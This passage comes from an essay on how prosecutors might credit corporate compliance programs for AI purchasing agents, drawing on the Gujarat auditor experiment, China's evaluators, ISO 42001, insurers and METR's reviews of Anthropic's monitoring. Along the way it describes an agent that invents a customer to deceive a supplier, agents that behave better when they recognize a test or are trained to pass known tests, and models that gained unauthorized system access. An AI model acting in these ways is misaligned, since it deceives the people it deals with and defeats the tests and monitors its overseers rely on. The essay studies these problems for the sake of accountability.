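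Suppose an employee claims that her manager passed her over because of her race, and the employer replies that it has a grievance procedure. A careful judge would ask how many employees had used it, how many had won and whether any had suffered for complaining, while a deferential judge would check only that the procedure exists.

In a 2015 article based on the same data, Krieger, Best and Edelman found that employers won more often when judges deferred uncritically in this way. The deference may not have caused all of those wins, because a judge who had already decided a claim was weak could have mentioned the grievance procedure as an extra reason. Some of the deference after 1998 may also reflect a change in the law. That year the Supreme Court gave employers a defense to some harassment claims if, among other things, they took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and an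 anti-harassment policy is common evidence of such care.

A supplier suing over an agent's lie would be in a similar position to these employees, since it has never seen the monitor work and may not be able to afford an expert. If most large companies adopt a dashboard and an approval policy for their agents, judges may come to see a company that has both as careful.

### Measuring effort instead of results

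The Justice Department hired Hui Chen as its compliance consultant to help prosecutors tell working programs from paper ones. She served from November 2015 to June 2017 and drafted the first version of the department's evaluation questions. Companies under investigation brought her large binders of policies and counts of their financial controls, but no evidence that they had tested the controls or tracked how often employees broke them. Some cited in their defense how many times they had trained the wrongdoer on the subject of the offense, even though the training hadn't prevented it.

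In *Why Compliance Programs Fail*, Chen and Soltes (2018) blame much of the failure on poor measurement. In a survey they cite, only 70 percent of companies tried to measure whether their compliance programs worked. Only a third of those, or less than a quarter of all the companies surveyed, were confident that they used the right measures. The most common measure of training was the share of employees who finished it.

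Even an accurate figure can mislead if the company leaves out the number needed to interpret it. A company that disciplined five employees may have punished every rule-breaker, or it may have left 45 others unpunished, perhaps because they were senior or earned a lot of money. More calls to a hotline may mean more misconduct or more trust in the hotline. Chen and Soltes suggest having testers call the hotline, timing the company's response and surveying employees, then using statistics to separate the explanations. For training, they would compare what employees knew before and after the course.

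The department published better questions and warned that they were not a checklist, but Soltes saw companies treat them as a manual and pick data that made their programs look effective. Companies could easily treat the department's new questions about AI the same way. A wholesaler might answer that its monitor read 120,000 emails last year and that every buyer signed the AI policy, and both statements could be true even if the monitor never caught a lie.

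### China's outside evaluators

China has tried using outside evaluators to judge whether companies have really changed. In March 2020 it began a pilot in six local prosecutors' offices, which could drop charges against companies that reformed their compliance. In June 2021 the Supreme People's Procuratorate (the national prosecuting authority) and eight other bodies created a formal system of third-party evaluation. The scheme went nationwide in April 2022.

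Under this system, a committee keeps a list of lawyers, accountants, tax advisers and other specialists, and draws a team from it for each case. The team reviews the company's reform plan, checks its progress and writes a report, which prosecutors consider before deciding whether to charge. The committee can also send inspectors without notice to check on the team.

According to the Procuratorate, prosecutors had handled 5,150 such cases by the end of 2022 and used outside evaluators in 3,577 of them. They had decided not to charge 1,498 companies that completed their reforms, while 67 companies had failed the evaluation. By those figures, about 96 percent passed. The threat of prosecution may have made companies work hard, or the evaluators may have been lenient. The pass rate is consistent with either explanation, and whether the companies reoffended would be better evidence.

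Chinese prosecutors and scholars have repeatedly complained of "paper compliance", in which a company adopts suitable documents for the evaluation and then carries on as before. Many of the companies were small, and evaluators often had only a few months to judge them. In some places the company paid its evaluators. The Chinese scheme rewards reform after an offense, so a company has to perform well only during the evaluation. An AI agent makes paper compliance easier, since the wholesaler could turn on every check for the evaluation and turn half of them off the day after it ended.

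### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much stronger evidence about independent checking. Since 1996, the state had required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

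Some auditors had evidently filed reports without taking the readings. Plants and auditors both said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the readings. The rules had looked strict, since an auditor could lose its certification for filing false reports and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the arrangement. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for a new system, which had four parts:

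- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the real cost of the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings more closely received higher pay, from about $700 to $1,050 per audit.

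The other plants kept choosing and paying their auditors. Late in the second year, the engineers also took unannounced readings at a sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare how honest the auditors were in the two groups. In the table, "just under the limit" means 75 to 100 percent of the limit.

| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
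| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Independent readings of airborne particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

At plants that chose their own auditors, the auditors reported that only 7 percent of particle readings exceeded the limit, while independent engineers found that 59 percent did. Auditors seem to have preferred figures just under the limit, which showed compliance without attracting attention.

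The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems, and they reported more honestly about the plants assigned to them than about the plants that had hired them, so the improvement came largely from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from choosing better auditors. But some false reporting continued. At the assigned plants, 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of independent readings.

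About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so an honest report exposed those plants to the greatest risk. The estimated reduction also depends partly on a few very high readings at plants in the old system. Capping the top 1 percent of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations.

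Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing. They also think some of the changes would fail on their own. For instance, an assigned auditor whom nobody checks could still take a bribe, and an auditor who depends on the plant for next year's contract would have reason to be lenient even with occasional checks.

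A regulator could adapt this design for AI agents. Companies that wanted credit would pay a fixed fee into a pool before any offense, the regulator would assign each one a tester, and a second tester would repeat a fifth of the work. If each report has a 20 percent chance of a repeat test, a tester who falsifies reports for 15 companies will escape every check only about 3.5 percent of the time:

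0.8^15 ≈ 0.035

The experiment lasted two years in one state, and auditors of AI agents have no agreed measurement comparable to a laboratory reading. Honest reports also mattered in Gujarat because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of the plants. If a bad test result had no consequences for the wholesaler, an honest tester would have little effect on how the wholesaler ran its agent.

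### Running the agent again

Besides running simulated negotiations, a tester can recreate the one in which the AI agent lied, with the same instructions, customer list and refusal from the pan maker, to see whether it would lie again. A prosecutor can't do this with a human buyer. Running the negotiation 1,000 times would measure how often the agent invents a customer and how often the email check stops the lie, neither of which can be learned from the company's written policies.

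Credit for controlling AI agents should therefore depend more on tests than on documents. A company would get little credit for a written rule against false claims alone, since anyone can test whether the agent follows it. Documents would still matter for what a tester can't rerun, such as who approved the agent's permissions and what the purchasing manager did after an alert.

This advantage disappears if the vendor has retired the model. Even if the log identifies the version that wrote to the pan maker, a tester can no longer run it. The wholesaler could ask the vendor to keep old versions available for investigations, or use a model whose files it can store itself. Otherwise, the best evidence is a dated test that an outsider ran before the offense.

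Detecting rare violations also takes many test runs, just as it takes a large random sample. The runs cost little, but someone has to write scenarios with enough different suppliers and situations to make them informative.

An agent may also behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model might learn to tell tests from real work without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

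Cotra (2026) raises a related problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. AI companies publish their models' scores on alignment benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. A vendor could likewise train a purchasing agent on the negotiations that testers usually use, and the agent would then pass without having become honest in general.

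Testers can make it harder for the agent to recognize a test by building cases from the wholesaler's real negotiations and keeping them secret. They can also compare test results with a random sample of live emails. If the agent lies in none of 2,000 tests but in 3 of 500 real negotiations, the tests are probably unrealistic. Planting violations avoids much of this problem, because the tester writes the false claim and gives it directly to the monitor. An agent that behaves better during tests can make the estimate of how often it lies too low, but it doesn't change the share of planted lies that a separate monitor catches.

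### Outsiders judging a developer's monitoring

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's evidence about its own safeguards. Anthropic is both a developer and a deployer, because it uses its models extensively inside the company. A detailed appendix to its August 2026 risk report describes how it monitors that use and how well the monitoring performed in tests.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act on aims their developers did not intend, was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently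 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring, even if every published statement was true. Anyone assessing the wholesaler's program should likewise see the failures the wholesaler doesn't publish, including the lies its monitor missed.

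Why a company has a good record also matters for credit. If the wholesaler's agent told no lies last year because it handled only routine reorders at fixed prices, the record provides little evidence that the monitoring works. The wholesaler would learn how good its controls were only after letting the agent negotiate.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their October review as relatively lightweight, since it relied only on the internal report and not on Anthropic's underlying records. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

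METR had much more access for two documents it published on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected the supporting evidence.

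The reviewers learned more when they had greater access, but readers had to take more on trust. This would be less of a problem for compliance credit, because the wholesaler could show confidential records to a prosecutor or a court without publishing them. A credit scheme could also copy a practice from METR (2026), which explained how its review had changed between two successive versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

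Preparing records for outside reviewers can also help a company find incidents it missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company discovered these transcripts in August while assembling records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as serious.

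Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside.

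The reviews published after Gyges wrote in September were critical enough to show that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. But outsiders can't see whether METR held back other criticism. The greater weakness is that Anthropic's cooperation with METR is voluntary, whereas a plant in Gujarat could not dismiss its assigned auditor.

Cotra argues, more fundamentally, that it is too early to speak of auditing companies' claims about whether powerful AI systems might escape human control, because there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. The wholesaler's case is easier because testers can define a false claim about a customer, compare it with the sales records and count how often it occurs.

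### ISO 42001 certificates

Many companies will want something simpler to show a prosecutor, such as a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organizations manage AI. A company that follows it assigns responsibility, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, runs internal audits and corrects the failures it finds. The standard lists 38 controls, and the company must say which it uses and why it leaves out any others.

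An outside certifier reads the documents, interviews staff and samples records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The certifier examines the management system and does not certify that any particular agent is honest or safe. The wholesaler could get a certificate with a monitor that catches 10 percent of lies if it had assessed the risk, set its own targets and recorded its plans to improve. It could also limit the certificate to its hiring software and leave out the purchasing agent.

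The company chooses and pays the certifier, as plants did in Gujarat before the experiment. Accreditation bodies supervise certifiers and watch some of their audits, but a certifier who knows that someone is watching has reason to be unusually careful. Unannounced repeat audits by a different firm would be a better check.

The standard is too new for anyone to know whether certified companies have fewer AI incidents. The nearest evidence concerns OHSAS 18001, an older workplace safety management standard. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel compared certified American workplaces with similar ones and found that those seeking certification already had fewer injuries. After certification, injuries and illnesses fell by about another 20 percent. This is encouraging for management standards generally, although the employers reported the injuries themselves. AI incidents can also be harder to detect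 than injuries, because the victim, such as a supplier that an agent lied to, may never know.

A prosecutor could reasonably treat an ISO 42001 certificate as evidence that someone at the wholesaler was responsible for AI and reviewed its risks. The prosecutor should give it little weight as evidence that the monitor worked, unless the auditor also tested the monitor.

### Insurers' requirements

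An insurer has a stronger reason than a certifier to get its assessment right, because it pays if it is wrong. But the company still chooses the insurer and pays the premium. Insurers that cover cyberattacks already ask applicants about controls such as backups and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), and some charge more or refuse cover if a control is missing.

There is some evidence that questionnaire answers predict losses. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers with their claims. Companies that had hardened their systems, for example by turning off functions they didn't need, were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident. These companies may have been more careful in other ways, and Marsh McLennan sells insurance and security advice. But the comparison checked the answers against actual claims, so the broker could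 rank controls by how well they predicted claims.

Insurers often rely on what the applicant tells them. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics company that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had claimed to use multi-factor authentication on its servers but used it only on its firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation. Travelers discovered the missing control after the attack, much as a prosecutor would.

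Insurers have an especially poor record of supervising corporate conduct. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who buy and sell liability insurance for company directors and found that insurers did almost nothing to monitor the companies they covered. The insurers charged riskier companies somewhat more and passed on the cost of claims. An insurer can profit that way without preventing any misconduct.

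Some insurers have moved to exclude AI from their ordinary liability policies, while specialists such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offer cover linked to tests of the AI system. Regular testing before and during a policy would be more useful to a prosecutor than a questionnaire, particularly if the insurer lost money when its tests were too easy. These products are too new to have a public claims record showing whether tested agents cause less harm.

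Even a careful insurer tries to reduce claims rather than violations. A lie that the pan maker never discovers costs the insurer nothing, and many policies don't cover criminal fines. Standard liability policies also often forbid the company to make voluntary payments without the insurer's consent. When the wholesaler found eight earlier lies and repaid the suppliers $70,000, it did what a prosecutor would most want to reward, but its insurer could have refused to reimburse it. A prosecutor should treat an insurer's approval as evidence of a good program only if the policy at least allows the company to correct and report the problems it finds through monitoring.
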